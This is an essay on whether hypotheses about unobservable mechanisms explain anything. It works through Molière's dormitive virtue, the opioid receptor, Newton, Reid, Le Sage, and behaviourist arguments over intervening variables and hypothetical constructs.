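# Do Hypotheses About Unobservable Mechanisms Add Understanding or Only Complexity?

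## What does it mean to explain a regularity by something unobserved?

Much of science consists of finding regularities and trying to explain them. A regularity is a stable pattern among things that people can observe, such as metal expanding in the heat, willow bark bringing down a fever, or opium making people sleep. Scientists have often tried to explain such a pattern by supposing that something nobody has observed is responsible for it. They argued about atoms and genes long before anyone had detected either. Philosophers call this a posit, an entity, state or process that a theory takes to exist although nobody has observed it.

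The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes the problem that unobservable entities posed for twentieth-century empiricists, who held that knowledge has to rest on experience. Their principles required them to reject atoms, fields and genes, but theories that used these entities were producing revolutionary results. An older and simpler question is whether claiming that one thing causes another through something hidden helps anyone understand the matter better or only makes the account longer.

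### The candidate and the pharmacologist

The standard example is a joke from the end of Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a board of mock doctors examines a candidate for the profession. The first examiner asks why opium induces sleep. The candidate answers in dog Latin that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a sleep-inducing power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The second examiner asks about rhubarb and senna, which doctors of the time gave as purges, and the candidate says they have a purgative power. The chorus applauds both answers.

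A modern pharmacologist would instead answer that opium contains morphine, which binds to opioid receptors (protein molecules on the surface of nerve cells). This binding makes the cells less active, and the person becomes drowsy.

The two answers have the same outline. There is an observed cause A, someone taking opium, and an observed effect B, that person falling asleep. Each answer puts an intermediate link M between them:

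A → M → B

M is the dormitive virtue for the candidate and the occupied receptor for the pharmacologist. The same diagram fits both the joke and the medical explanation, so the difference must lie in how much each person claims about M.

The candidate claims very little. Elanor Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* gives the general form of his answer, which is that a thing reliably does X because it has an X-ing virtue. Anyone can fill in that form without having studied the thing, and this is how the candidate answers the question about rhubarb. His contemporary Joseph Glanvill called such explanations "an empty dry return to the Question". Malebranche complained that philosophers gave fire as many faculties as it had effects, including one for drying things and another for hardening them.

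Taylor shows how two of the objections are connected. If "has a dormitive virtue" only means "reliably induces sleep", the answer is circular. The candidate could reply that the virtue is a real thing in the opium, distinct from the sleep it causes. That avoids the circularity, but he must then say what this thing is, and he can say only that it causes sleep. A third objection is that he leaves out the causal detail of how opium induces sleep.

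Still, the answer has a little content, as Taylor also allows. It attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings, and that could have been false. People might fall asleep because they take opium in dark, quiet rooms, or because a doctor has told them that they will. Someone who believes in the virtue has to expect opium to bring sleep even in a bright room, to a person who does not know what he has swallowed.

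The receptor hypothesis would have explained as little as the dormitive virtue if pharmacologists had claimed only that the patient's body contains something on which opium acts, and had named it "the opioid receptor". *The opioid receptor* (Fairbanks and Peterson, 2023) traces how researchers came to claim more than this while the receptor was still hypothetical. In 1915 the chemist J. Pohl reported that a modified codeine reversed the slowed breathing that morphine causes in rabbits and dogs. Later pharmacologists explained such reversals by supposing that morphine works by occupying a site, and that a similar molecule can keep morphine out by fitting the site without activating it. Many opioids also come in two mirror-image forms with the same ordinary physical and chemical properties, and often one form relieves pain while the other has almost no effect. That would be strange if the drug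 simply soaked into cells, but it makes sense if the drug has to fit a pocket of a particular shape. By 1954, before anyone had detected such a pocket, A. H. Beckett had described what it would have to look like.

Candace Pert and Solomon Snyder detected opioid receptors in 1973. They made naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine, radioactive and measured where it stuck. It stuck to nervous tissue in the brain and intestine. Opioids in their active mirror-image form displaced it, but the opposite forms did not, nor did serotonin or histamine. The finding implied, according to *Opioidergic pathways and kisspeptin in the regulation of female reproduction in mammals*, that the body makes opioid-like substances, and in 1975 researchers found two of them in pig brain. In the 1990s molecular biologists cloned the three classic types of receptor, called mu, delta and kappa. In mice bred without the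 mu type, morphine neither relieved pain nor slowed breathing. Crystal structures of the receptors followed in 2012.

Fairbanks and Peterson do not list sleep among the effects that disappear in those mice. Lynch, Lima and colleagues (2023), in *Opioids, sleep, analgesia and respiratory depression*, do hold the mu receptor responsible for sedation, but the steps from receptor to sleep are less settled than those from drug to receptor. *Electrocortical changes associating sedation and respiratory depression by the opioid analgesic fentanyl* proposes two routes. Opioids may damp the pain pathways, which also help to keep the brain alert, or they may inhibit a separate set of arousal circuits in the brainstem. So the arrow from M to B leaves out further intermediate links, some of them conjectural. An account describes a mechanism if it sets out parts and activities organised so that together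 they produce the regularity. The pharmacologist has a mechanism with gaps, whereas the candidate's virtue has no parts.

Opium does not always make people sleep, and the parts matter most in explaining the exceptions. Lynch and colleagues note that opiates can cause either sedation or wakefulness, depending on the site of action, the receptor type and the dose. *Mu-opioid receptor-expressing neurons in the paraventricular thalamus modulate chronic morphine-induced wake alterations* reports that long exposure to morphine made laboratory animals more wakeful. It also cites a finding that morphine suppresses a group of sleep-promoting cells in rats, and that a drug that blocks the mu receptor prevents this. If morphine quietens the cells that carry the receptor, it should make an animal drowsy where those cells keep it awake, and wakeful where they put it to sleep. The candidate could only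 add a second virtue that causes wakefulness, and could not predict when opium would have one effect or the other.

### Three ways of being unobserved

Some things are unobserved only because nobody has looked yet. A plumber infers a burst pipe from a damp patch, then opens the wall and sees the pipe.

Some other things can be detected only with instruments. Pert and Snyder, for example, inferred the opioid receptor from the pattern in their measurements of radioactivity.

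Other things are unobservable in principle, because nothing could count as detecting them apart from the effects they are supposed to explain. The dormitive virtue seems to be one of these, at least if one takes it as a distinct power. Anything a chemist found in the opium would be a substance with some structure, and anything a physician found in the patient would be an effect. Early modern writers had this in mind when they used "occult power" as an insult.

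Something first posited as a hypothesis can later be detected, as the receptor was in 1973, and philosophers disagree about whether it then counts as observed. "Unobservable" usually means not detectable by unaided perception, and in that sense the receptor is still unobservable. Other writers count whatever an instrument detects as observed. The choice matters most to someone like Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science aims at truth only about the observable parts of the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*. *Expanding the Empirical Realm* argues that if a theory already fits everything observable, a scientist with van Fraassen's aim has no reason to extend the range of observation, since new observations can only spoil the fit. But scientists do want to extend it.

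### Prediction, explanation and understanding

Whether a posit "adds" anything also depends on what one hoped to get from it. Rough definitions will do for a start:

- Prediction is saying what people will observe before they observe it.
- Explanation is answering why something happened, or why a regularity holds.
- Understanding is grasping an explanation well enough to work out cases that it does not mention.

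Philosophers dispute the last of these in particular, so it is only a working definition.

One can predict something without explaining it. Friedrich Sertürner, who isolated morphine in the early 1800s, tried it on himself and three young men. By Fairbanks and Peterson's account, 30 milligrams brought a light euphoria, 60 brought fatigue, and 90 brought confusion and sedation. A physician can predict a good deal from those results, though they only link a dose (A) to an effect (B) and include no mechanism (M). Likewise, in the Internet Encyclopedia's example, a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. One can also explain something that could not have been predicted. Forty years of heavy smoking can explain a man's lung cancer even though it never made the cancer probable, so nobody could have predicted it with confidence.

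Understanding is harder to define. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a demon that can predict everything because it knows the laws and initial state of the universe exactly. He argued that it would still lack understanding, because it could not tell causes from mere sequences. When a searchlight sweeps the sky, the beam's earlier positions do not cause the later ones, but the demon would predict them as well as it predicts the effects of real causes. At the other extreme, a patient can correctly repeat that morphine "binds to mu receptors" and have no idea what follows from it.

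Not everyone separates the three so sharply. Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the mid-twentieth century, held that to explain an event is to show, from laws and circumstances, that it was to be expected, and that this is the sense in which we understand it. The candidate's answer nearly passes this test. He could argue that opium has a dormitive virtue, that whatever has a dormitive virtue puts people to sleep, and that opium therefore puts people to sleep. This argument is valid, but Hempel also required a law of nature among the premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out, and the second premise looks more like a definition than a law.

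Pierre Duhem, the physicist and philosopher, by contrast denied that physical theories explain anything. He held that they represent experimental laws in an orderly form and that explanation belongs to metaphysics. This disagreement is partly verbal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a realist sense of "explain", in which the thing posited has to exist, from an epistemic sense, in which it only has to organise experience. Two people could agree about every experiment on morphine and still disagree about whether receptors explain the results, because they use the word in different senses.

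### What a posit costs

"Complexity" is even more ambiguous, with at least five meanings. A posit can add entities, new kinds of entity, or constants whose values the theory leaves open and someone has to fit to the data. It can also make the theory longer to state or the calculations harder.

A hypothesis can add many entities without adding many kinds of entity. Every nervous system contains vast numbers of receptors, but they belong to few kinds. The number of proposed opioid receptor classes has both risen and fallen. W. R. Martin and colleagues proposed mu, kappa and sigma. Delta was added later, and sigma was removed because it did not behave like an opioid receptor. Pharmacologists then inferred subtypes within each class, but geneticists found only one gene per class.

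Lynch and colleagues attribute seven effects to the mu receptor: pain relief, sedation, slowed breathing, a slowed heart, nausea, vomiting and a sluggish gut. The candidate would need a separate virtue for each effect, while the pharmacologist needs only one kind of receptor. But to someone who wanted to explain only sleep, the receptor would seem needlessly complicated.

With adjustable numbers it is possible to be more exact. In the textbook model of two drugs competing for one site, a blocker forces the physician to multiply the opioid dose to get the same effect, and the multiplier is

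1 + [B]/K

where [B] is the concentration of the blocker and K is a constant that measures how loosely the blocker binds to the site. K does not depend on which opioid the blocker is competing with. Ten opioids therefore share one K, while someone who merely records the ten multipliers has ten separate numbers and no reason to expect them to agree. (Each opioid still needs numbers of its own for how tightly it binds and how strongly it acts.) Fairbanks and Peterson describe experiments of roughly this kind, in which the blocker nalorphine shifted the dose-response curves in parallel, and a comparison of ten opioids pointed to a common site. They also report that nalorphine did not always behave so neatly: it opposed morphine's pain relief more at lower doses than at higher ones. Corrections for that sort of thing tend to bring the extra numbers back.

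The candidate's theory is much simpler on the last two counts. It can be stated in one short sentence, and sleep follows from it at once. The pharmacologist's theory fills a textbook, and getting from the shape of a receptor to a drowsy patient requires working through cells and circuits that researchers only partly understand. Calling either theory "simpler" therefore means little unless we specify the count.

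### The dispute

Defenders of posits hold that M explains why the regularity holds and predicts where it will fail. The receptor account predicts what naloxone will do to someone who has just taken 90 milligrams of morphine, which can't be predicted from Sertürner's numbers. It also gave researchers a reason to look for the body's own opioids, which nobody would have sought on the basis of a dosage table.

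Critics answer that everything on the defenders' list is one more regularity among observable things. Naloxone wakes the patient, the mirror-image drug does very little, and morphine does not work on mice bred without a certain gene. These regularities, the critics say, are all that anyone can check in the receptor theory. "Receptor" is then a name for a long list of them, much as "dormitive virtue" was a name for a list with one item. Whether one can always remove M in this way is partly a formal question, but the critics' suspicion does not depend on the formal details.

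The critic's second point is that explanations have to stop somewhere. An occupied receptor makes people sleepy because it quietens certain cells, but if we keep asking why, the pharmacologist eventually has to answer that this is simply how such things behave. That is a regularity with no M behind it, so the critic asks why it was wrong to stop at the opium. Some philosophers are happy to stop at powers. Taylor discusses the dispositional essentialists, who think that the most basic properties of things are powers with nothing further beneath them. One of them, Alexander Bird, explains why there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium by uranium's disposition to chain-react and explode before it gets that big. Taylor points out that this explanation has the same form as the candidate's.

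The defender can reply that it matters how much is explained by whatever the explanation stops at. Here, one receptor accounts for seven effects, the blockers and the mirror images. Someone who had only the list would have no basis for grouping those items or guessing the next one. The critic can grant this and still ask whether the receptor is a discovery about the body or a convenient way to remember the list.

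## Why did Newton, Reid and others distrust hypotheses about hidden causes?

Criticism of hypotheses about hidden causes took shape in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, beginning with explanations of planetary motion. Astronomers could describe how the planets moved, but nobody could see anything moving them. René Descartes supposed that a vortex, a whirlpool of very fine fluid matter, surrounds the sun and carries the planets around it, as swirling water carries bits of straw.

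Descartes thought he was getting rid of explanations like the "dormitive virtue" said to make opium cause sleep. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he complained that the "substantial forms" and similar qualities used by Aristotle's followers are harder to understand than the things they should explain. He used only the size, shape, position and motion of particles, which everyone knew from larger bodies. He explained even weight as a kind of push, in which fine matter moving away from the earth forces other bodies down into the space it leaves. He accepted that many of the particles were too small to see. He argued that a tree is larger in the evening than in the morning, so it must have gained some matter, though nobody has ever seen that matter arrive.

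Descartes argued that he could work out what the particles were like, just as someone used to machines can look at a few of the parts and guess the rest. But he admitted that God could have produced everything we see in many different ways, just as a craftsman can build two clocks that look the same and keep equally good time but have completely different works inside. Descartes said he would be content if his account fitted the phenomena, since medicine and engineering need nothing more.

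Descartes took much of this back almost at once. He compared his reasoning to decoding a message by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet and finding that the result makes good sense. The writer might have used another code and meant something else, but this is hard to believe, especially if the message is long. Descartes thought that his few principles likewise fitted so many facts about magnets, fire and the heavens that they were at least "morally certain", meaning certain enough for everyday life.

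The comparisons with a clock and a cipher lead to opposite conclusions. Many mechanisms can turn the hands of a clock, so we can learn little about the works from the hands. But very few keys will turn a page of gibberish into Latin, so a key that does is probably the right one. Descartes needed a way to tell which case his vortices resembled, and Ernan McMullin, in *The Impact of Newton's Principia on the Philosophy of Science*, finds that he gave little practical help with this.

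Isaac Newton thought the planets' motions showed that the vortices were impossible. He opened the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition of his *Principia* in 1713, with this argument. Johannes Kepler had found that each planet speeds up as it nears the sun, so that the line from sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If a fluid carries the planet, the time the fluid takes to go round must then grow as the square of its distance from the sun. But Kepler had also found that, from one planet to the next, the time of a full orbit grows only as the 3/2 power of the distance. A layer of fluid four times as far out as another would therefore have to take 16 times as long to go round by the first rule, but 8 times as long by the second. The smaller whirlpools around Jupiter and Saturn could float undisturbed in the large one only if all its layers took the same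 time, and no single fluid can meet all three requirements.

Newton drew consequences from the hypothesis of vortices and showed that they clashed, so his complaint here was that the hypothesis was false. Some historians hold that he objected only to empty speculation, and they cite the vortices as a hypothesis without testable consequences, which can't be quite right if he tested them. Newton also held that nobody should have admitted the hypothesis to science at all, and for this he needed another argument.

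### Gravity without its cause

Newton's own account of the planets shows what he wanted instead. For a planet moving in a circle of radius r with period T, the acceleration towards the sun is

4π²r / T²

For circular orbits, Kepler's rule that T² is proportional to r³ implies that the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². (The real orbits are ellipses, which take more work.) The argument derives a law of force from observed motions and the laws of mechanics, without a hypothesis about a hidden mechanism. This is roughly what Newton meant by "deducing" a proposition from the phenomena. He then extended the law by induction from the observed cases to all bodies.

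His French and German critics replied that he had explained nothing and that a universal "attraction" was one more occult quality. Newton answered in the *General Scholium* that he had not been able to deduce the cause of gravity's properties from the phenomena, and added "hypotheses non fingo", or "I feign no hypotheses". He counted anything not deduced from the phenomena as a hypothesis, and excluded all hypotheses from experimental philosophy, "whether of occult qualities or mechanical". This ruled out Descartes's fluid as well as the powers it was meant to replace. In a letter to his editor, Roger Cotes, he explained that by hypotheses he meant propositions assumed without any experimental proof. He thought it enough that gravity really exists, acts by the laws he had set out, and accounts for the motions of the heavenly bodies and the sea.

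Newton's "attraction" may still seem to be a dormitive virtue. McMullin distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, the sun does something to the earth. In the second, the earth merely has a disposition to move in a certain way when the sun is at a certain distance, with the cause left open. Newton claimed only the second, which resembles the candidate's answer about opium. But unlike the candidate, Newton gave a formula for the attraction between any two masses at any distance, and the same formula covered the moon, the tides and the planets. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley thought physics should stop at such descriptions. He held that "force" only describes how bodies tend to move, and that real causes are a matter for metaphysics. Newton never accepted this and kept looking for the cause of gravity.

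Newton refused to admit a hypothesis that fitted everything known. As early as 1672 he had insisted that his theory of colours followed directly from experiments and did not rest on its agreement with all the phenomena. McMullin suggests that Newton feared the kind of error that comes from guessing at hidden causes. A law generalised too far from observed cases can survive an exception with a narrower range, but a wrong guess about a hidden cause may have to be abandoned entirely, as when physicists give up particles of light for waves. Newton added a rule to the third edition of the *Principia* that fits this reading. As Walsh quotes it in *Newton's 4th Rule for Natural Philosophy*, results gathered by induction should stand as true or very nearly true, whatever hypotheses anyone sets against them, until further phenomena correct them.

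All the same, Newton speculated about hidden causes for most of his life. In the 1670s he described an ether, a very fine medium, that might condense in the pores of the earth and so draw bodies downwards. He began his *Opticks* (1704) by promising not to explain light by hypotheses, but ended it with a series of "Queries", which he extended in later editions. In some of them he asked whether an elastic ether causes gravity and bends light, and whether vibrations in it travel along the optic nerve to produce sight. In the 1717 edition he said he had posed the cause of gravity as a question because he did not consider it established.

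Newton used the word "hypothesis" inconsistently. Ducheyne notes in *An editorial history of Newton's regulae philosophandi* that the first two of Newton's rules of reasoning appeared in the first edition of the *Principia* as "Hypothesis I" and "Hypothesis II". Despite the slogan, Newton imagined many hidden causes, but he kept them apart from what he claimed to know.

### Reid's rule

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who had lectured on the *Principia*, turned Newton's practice into a general rule and applied it to the study of the mind. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he wrote that when people first looked for causes, they naturally guessed. They saw that a living man breathes and a dead one does not, and concluded that the soul is breath. Reid thought that talented people enjoy inventing such guesses and that everyone else is inclined to accept them. If a hypothesis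 is coherent, appeals to the imagination and accounts for familiar appearances, many people think it deserves belief. Descartes's system satisfied much of the learned world in this way for more than half a century.

Reid then argued that such guesses are almost bound to be wrong. We can often guess well about the works of other people, because their minds are like ours. But nature is the work of God, and a man guessing at its hidden machinery is like a child guessing how to fortify a city or draw up an army. He thought that if a thousand of the best minds in history tried to work out how the blood circulates without any knowledge of anatomy, they would not come near the truth in a thousand years. By his account, anatomists had made every discovery about the inside of the body by observation, which had refuted countless conjectures and never confirmed one.

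Reid's remedy was the first of Newton's rules, which says that we should admit only causes that are "both true and sufficient" to explain the phenomena. Reid read this as two tests. We need evidence that the cause really exists, and the cause must be enough to produce the effect. Todd Buras explains in *Thomas Reid's Common Sense Philosophy of Mind* (2018) that the evidence for the cause's existence has to be independent of the explanation, because it is too easy to think up several hypotheses that explain the same facts equally well.

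Reid's main target was David Hartley, an English physician who published a theory of the mind in 1749. Hartley held that objects cause tiny vibrations in the nerves and brain, which produce our sensations, and that even smaller vibrations, which he called "vibratiuncles", accompany our ideas. He reasoned that sights, sounds and some sensations of touch last for a moment after the object has gone, and that the other senses are probably similar. He thought only a vibration could persist in this way.

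Reid granted the first step but attacked the other two. The extension to taste and smell rested only on analogy, and vibration is not the only motion that continues by itself, since a spinning body keeps turning and a bent spring unbends. Nobody even knew that what happens in a nerve is motion. It might be pressure, attraction, or something not yet named.

The vibrations also failed the second test. Reid could find only two ways in which vibrations in a uniform medium differ: they can be quick or slow, and strong or weak. That suits hearing, where sounds are high or low and loud or soft. But tastes, smells and colours differ in kind, and each kind has its own range of strengths, so two scales are far too few. By contrast, Reid accepted vibrations of the air as a proper scientific explanation of sound, because we know they exist and they match the pitch and loudness of what we hear, even though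 nobody can say why a vibration should produce a sensation at all.

Reid's caution about nerves turned out to be justified. Physiologists now know that a nerve signal is a travelling electrical change, which was not among the motions Hartley considered.

### The reply from Hartley and Le Sage

Hartley had anticipated the objection. He argued that even if there is no direct evidence for an ether, the fact that it accounts for a great variety of phenomena is indirect evidence for it. Like Descartes, he compared a hypothesis to the key to a code, which we accept as the true one when it explains the code completely. He added that a good hypothesis helps us arrange the facts we have, find new ones and design decisive experiments.

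Reid answered that every clever man's hypothesis has had indirect evidence of this sort, including Descartes's vortices. He argued that finding the key to a code takes an understanding at least equal to its author's, and the author of nature is God. Reid accepted that hypotheses could suggest experiments, but in matters of belief he would "let just induction alone govern".

The reply rested on a logical point that the Genevan physicist Georges-Louis Le Sage also pressed. Induction extends a pattern from things we have observed to more things of the same sort. It can take us from falling stones to a falling moon, but never to a particle that nobody has observed. If Reid's standard applies everywhere, science has to give up on unobserved causes, because we can learn about them only by guessing and then judging the guess by how much it explains. Le Sage defended this method in a memoir published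 in 1804, after his death, as Larry Laudan records in *The Sources of Modern Methodology* (1981).

Le Sage had his own theory to protect. He supposed that the apparent attraction between bodies is really a push from tiny corpuscles, which fly through space in every direction at enormous speed. They strike a solitary body equally on all sides, so it stays where it is. Two bodies shield each other from some of the corpuscles, so each receives more blows on its outer side than on its inner side, and they move toward each other.

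The inverse-square law follows from the geometry. Suppose that the two bodies block the corpuscles over areas S₁ and S₂ and are a distance r apart. Seen from the second body, the first covers a part of the sky proportional to S₁/r². The second body misses the blows that would have come from that part of the sky, and the number it misses also depends on its own area. The force is therefore

F ∝ S₁S₂ / r²

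In Newton's law, the force depends on the bodies' masses, but in Le Sage's theory it depends on their areas. To make the two agree, Le Sage supposed that all matter is extremely porous. Almost all the corpuscles then pass through a body, so the matter deep inside it stops as many as the matter on its surface, and the blocking area is proportional to the mass.

This explanation is impressive by the standard Le Sage proposed, because it derives the law of gravity from collisions, which Newton never managed to do. But Le Sage added the porosity because the law required it. His theory also implied that a planet should meet more corpuscles in front than behind and gradually slow down, and he could make this effect as small as he liked by supposing that the corpuscles flew faster. James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in the nineteenth century that corpuscles with so much energy would soon make ordinary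 bodies white-hot. Physicists have since abandoned the theory. Reid feared hidden causes of this kind, which fit the facts because their inventors adjusted them to fit.

Hartley's remark about finding new facts suggests a stricter standard. Christiaan Huygens, who explained light by waves, had already said that the best support for a hypothesis comes when one uses it to foresee new phenomena and they turn out as expected. Le Sage's corpuscles did not do that. (William Whewell and John Stuart Mill later argued about how much such successes prove, with the wave theory's ether as a leading case.)

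### What would the rule have kept out?

Reid challenged defenders of hypotheses to name one useful discovery made by their method. One candidate came from anatomy, Reid's own favourite example. William Harvey argued in 1628 that blood must pass from the arteries to the veins through channels he could not see, because the heart pumps far more blood than the body could make from food. Marcello Malpighi saw the capillaries through a microscope in 1661. Reid could say that Harvey had reasoned strictly from what he observed and had not guessed. That is a fair description of Harvey, but many people who posit hidden causes would say the same of themselves.

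McMullin thinks that Reid's rule would also exclude Evangelista Torricelli's explanation of the barometer, because Torricelli reasoned from an effect to a cause that nobody had observed in the ordinary sense. He proposed that the weight of a "sea of air" pressing on the open surface of the mercury below held up the column. Robert Boyle supported him by pumping out the air above that surface and watching the column drop. A follower of Reid might answer that people already knew there was air, and that Boyle's pump acted on the air itself. But the hypothesis also explains the falling mercury, so even here it is hard to separate independent evidence from explanatory success.

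Scholars disagree about how much Reid meant to forbid. McMullin finds no sign that Reid was aiming only at wild speculation, and adds that his readers took the ban on hypotheses as absolute. Robert Callergård, in *The hypothesis of ether and Reid's interpretation of Newton's first rule* (1999), argues that Reid did not object to unobservable things as such, and that his objections to particular ethers were scientific. Reid's approval of air vibrations, which nobody can see, fits Callergård's reading, though his demand that induction alone should govern belief fits McMullin's.

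The opioid receptor shows a problem with the rule even on the milder reading. Before anyone detected it, pharmacologists had no reason to believe in it except the facts it would explain. Reid would have let them use the idea to plan experiments, but would have told them not to believe it yet. This seems too strict. Reid himself said that belief should be in proportion to the evidence, and by that principle a hypothesis that explains blockers and mirror-image drugs deserves some belief, though not certainty. He didn't draw this conclusion because of his comparison with the child, which was meant to show that any guess about nature starts with next to no chance of being right. The pharmacologists' guess was largely right, so the comparison was too pessimistic. Without it, Reid's argument supports caution about such hypotheses but doesn't justify a ban.

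### Did the rules follow the theories?

Laudan argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1981), a collection of historical essays, that scientists mostly adapted their rules of method to their theories, rather than settling the rules first and judging theories by them. As Andrew Lugg summarises the thesis in a review, *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis* (1984), the method of hypothesis flourished in the seventeenth century, when explanations by invisible particles were doing well. It declined in the early eighteenth century as Newton's ideas spread. Hartley and Le Sage revived it to defend their theories about unobservable things, and by the nineteenth century it was well established. One of Laudan's essays, *The epistemology of light*, connects the change in method with the long debate over ethers and other "subtle fluids".

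Lugg admired the book but doubted that the periods divide so neatly. Important eighteenth-century scientists, such as Buffon and Scheele, speculated as boldly as anyone in the nineteenth. Koch's work on anthrax and Semmelweis's on childbed fever, both from the nineteenth century, were as narrowly empirical as anything Newton's followers produced. Lugg also objected that Laudan relied on what people wrote about method, which may have had little to do with how they worked. Hartley and Le Sage were unusually philosophical scientists, so they make a poor sample.

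The quarrel over Hartley gives some support to Lugg's second doubt. Joseph Priestley, the chemist, championed Hartley's theory and attacked Reid's account of the mind. Yet according to *Reid and Priestley on Method and the Mind* (2002), he and Reid both took Newton's rules to be more basic than their own philosophies. They still disagreed about the mind, even though both held that a cause must be true and sufficient.

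## If a hidden link does its job, can it be left out?

Reid wanted evidence that a hidden cause exists before anyone relied on it. In the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists raised an objection that applies even to hidden causes that do exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their doctrine as the view that psychology is the science of behaviour and not of an inner mind. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued that psychologists could leave out inner states, because they would always have to go back to whatever had caused those states.

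Skinner set out the argument in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), using the case of an animal that has gone without water (A), becomes thirsty (M) and drinks (B). If we infer the thirst from the drinking, then "it drinks because it is thirsty" only repeats what we saw. If we infer it from the hours since the animal last drank, the thirst adds nothing to what those hours already tell us. Thirst doesn't help us control the animal either, because the way to make it thirsty is to withhold water or feed it salt. Skinner treated human motives in the same way. If someone tells us that a man stole a loaf because he was hungry, we still have to find out what made him hungry, and Skinner thought those conditions would be enough to explain the theft.

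His general argument is easiest to see as a pair of functions. Suppose that going without water fixes how thirsty the animal is, and that its thirst fixes how much it drinks:

M = f(A) and B = g(M), so B = g(f(A))

Drinking then depends lawfully on going without water, and a psychologist can measure that dependence without mentioning thirst. Skinner allowed only one exception, a "weak spot" in the chain, where going without water does not fully determine thirst or thirst does not fully determine drinking. Otherwise, he said, information about thirst might clarify the relation between going without water and drinking but could not alter it.

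Skinner's objection to inner states such as thirst was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to this kind of analysis. He conceded that someone with direct information about M could predict B without knowing A. Such information would be better to have, since the thirst is present now and its causes may lie in the past. But he thought it was seldom if ever available, and that nobody could yet alter the nervous system directly at the right moment. Unlike the equations, that part of his case depends on the technology of 1953.

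Clark Hull, whose own theory of learning was full of intermediate quantities, had already put the question to himself. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, quotes him asking why, given a secure chain of equations from one observable condition to another, anyone should "use several equations where one would do". Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence answered that the single equation would be so complicated that nobody could think of it all at once. (Neal Miller later objected to Skinner that the single equation stops being the simpler choice when many causes and many effects share one M.)

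Hull answered that a cause has to exist when it acts. Last week's training session is over, so it can't move the rat today, but a habit that the session left behind can. Hempel found this argument somewhat metaphysical, but he thought it had a practical point. Laws that directly link events across a gap in time have usually turned out to have a narrow scope and many exceptions.

### Habit strength and electrons

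Skinner's argument treats all middle links alike. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had already pointed out that psychologists were using one name for two very different things, and Hull's "habit strength" is their main example. Leaving out some complications, his formula was

H = C × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the size of the reward, t is the delay before it, t′ is the gap between the stimulus and the response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants that Hull fitted to his data. An experimenter can read all four variables off the laboratory notes.

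If H is only a name for this product, asking whether habit strength exists amounts to asking whether the rat's responses vary with the four variables in this way. Someone else could give the last factor its own name, such as "cumulative reinforcement", or name the product of two of the factors. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent sets of quantities that could be defined this way, one for each way of sorting the four factors into groups. No experiment could favour one set over another, because they all give the same predictions.

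MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed reserving the term "intervening variable" for quantities like these, which only summarise relations among observables. Electrical resistance is one, since stating a wire's resistance is the same as stating how much current a given voltage will drive through it. They used "hypothetical construct" for things like the electron, which physicists suppose exists and has properties beyond the observations that led them to propose it.

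Gases show how the logic differs. If a gas consists of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, it follows, with a few approximations, that its pressure multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. But the law doesn't imply that there are particles, so it could be true even if there were none. An intervening variable only summarises laws, so if those laws are true, it can't be wrong. MacCorquodale and Meehl called the extra content of a construct its "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

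MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that psychologists often slipped from one kind of concept to the other without noticing. Hull defined inhibition by an equation, then wrote about the bloodstream carrying away an inhibitory substance. Freud's followers might harmlessly introduce libido as a general name for sexual needs, but a few pages later it flows, gets dammed up and returns to its old channels, and these properties are supposed to explain things. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that the nervous system contains no fluid-filled pipes. They did not mind that libido was unobservable, since most of the useful ideas in physics were too. They held that an intervening variable needs only to be convenient, but a construct ought to be true, or at least compatible with what is known in neighbouring sciences.

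Skinner's argument is decisive against intervening variables. If "thirst" only names the step f(A) in the equation for drinking, we lose only a word by removing it. The argument is much weaker against hypothetical constructs. Skinner mentions physiologists' finding that several ways of making an animal drink all raise the concentration of dissolved substances in its body. If this rise leads to thirst, the equation B = g(f(A)) still follows. But the physiologist has also made a claim about the animal's body fluids, which could be false even if the hours without water predicted drinking perfectly. Someone who keeps only the equation has dropped that claim without showing that it was wrong or not worth making.

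### Rats that learned without food

In 1930, Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known test of whether psychologists can do without a middle link. Once a day, they ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points and counted how often each rat turned into a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food there and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on.

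Until the eleventh day, the third group did no better than the rats that never got food. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, it made about as few errors as the rats that had been fed there from the start. Tolman concluded that these rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The result is awkward for Hull's formula, where N counts rewarded trials. For the first ten days, the third group's N is 0, so the last factor is 0 and so is habit strength. After the first meal, N is 1. The rats fed from the start also had an N of 1 on their second day, when they were still making many mistakes. The formula therefore gives both groups the same habit strength when N is 1, even though they behaved very differently at that point, unless getting out of the maze counts as a reward.

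Skinner's argument survives this result, though the result seems to favour the hidden link. A behaviourist can write a better law, in which errors depend on how many times the rat has run the maze, fed or unfed, and on whether it found food on its last run. Both are observable, and the law fits all three groups. Tolman and Honzik refuted one law connecting A with B, but did not show that there is no such law.

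They did show that the law has to include events from many days earlier. On the eleventh morning, an observer could not have predicted from the rats' behaviour that morning that one more run, with food at the end, would nearly eliminate their errors. The observer would have needed a record of the previous ten days. Hull's point about causes that no longer exist and Skinner's concession both apply here, because the ten runs were over but whatever the rats had learned was still present in them.

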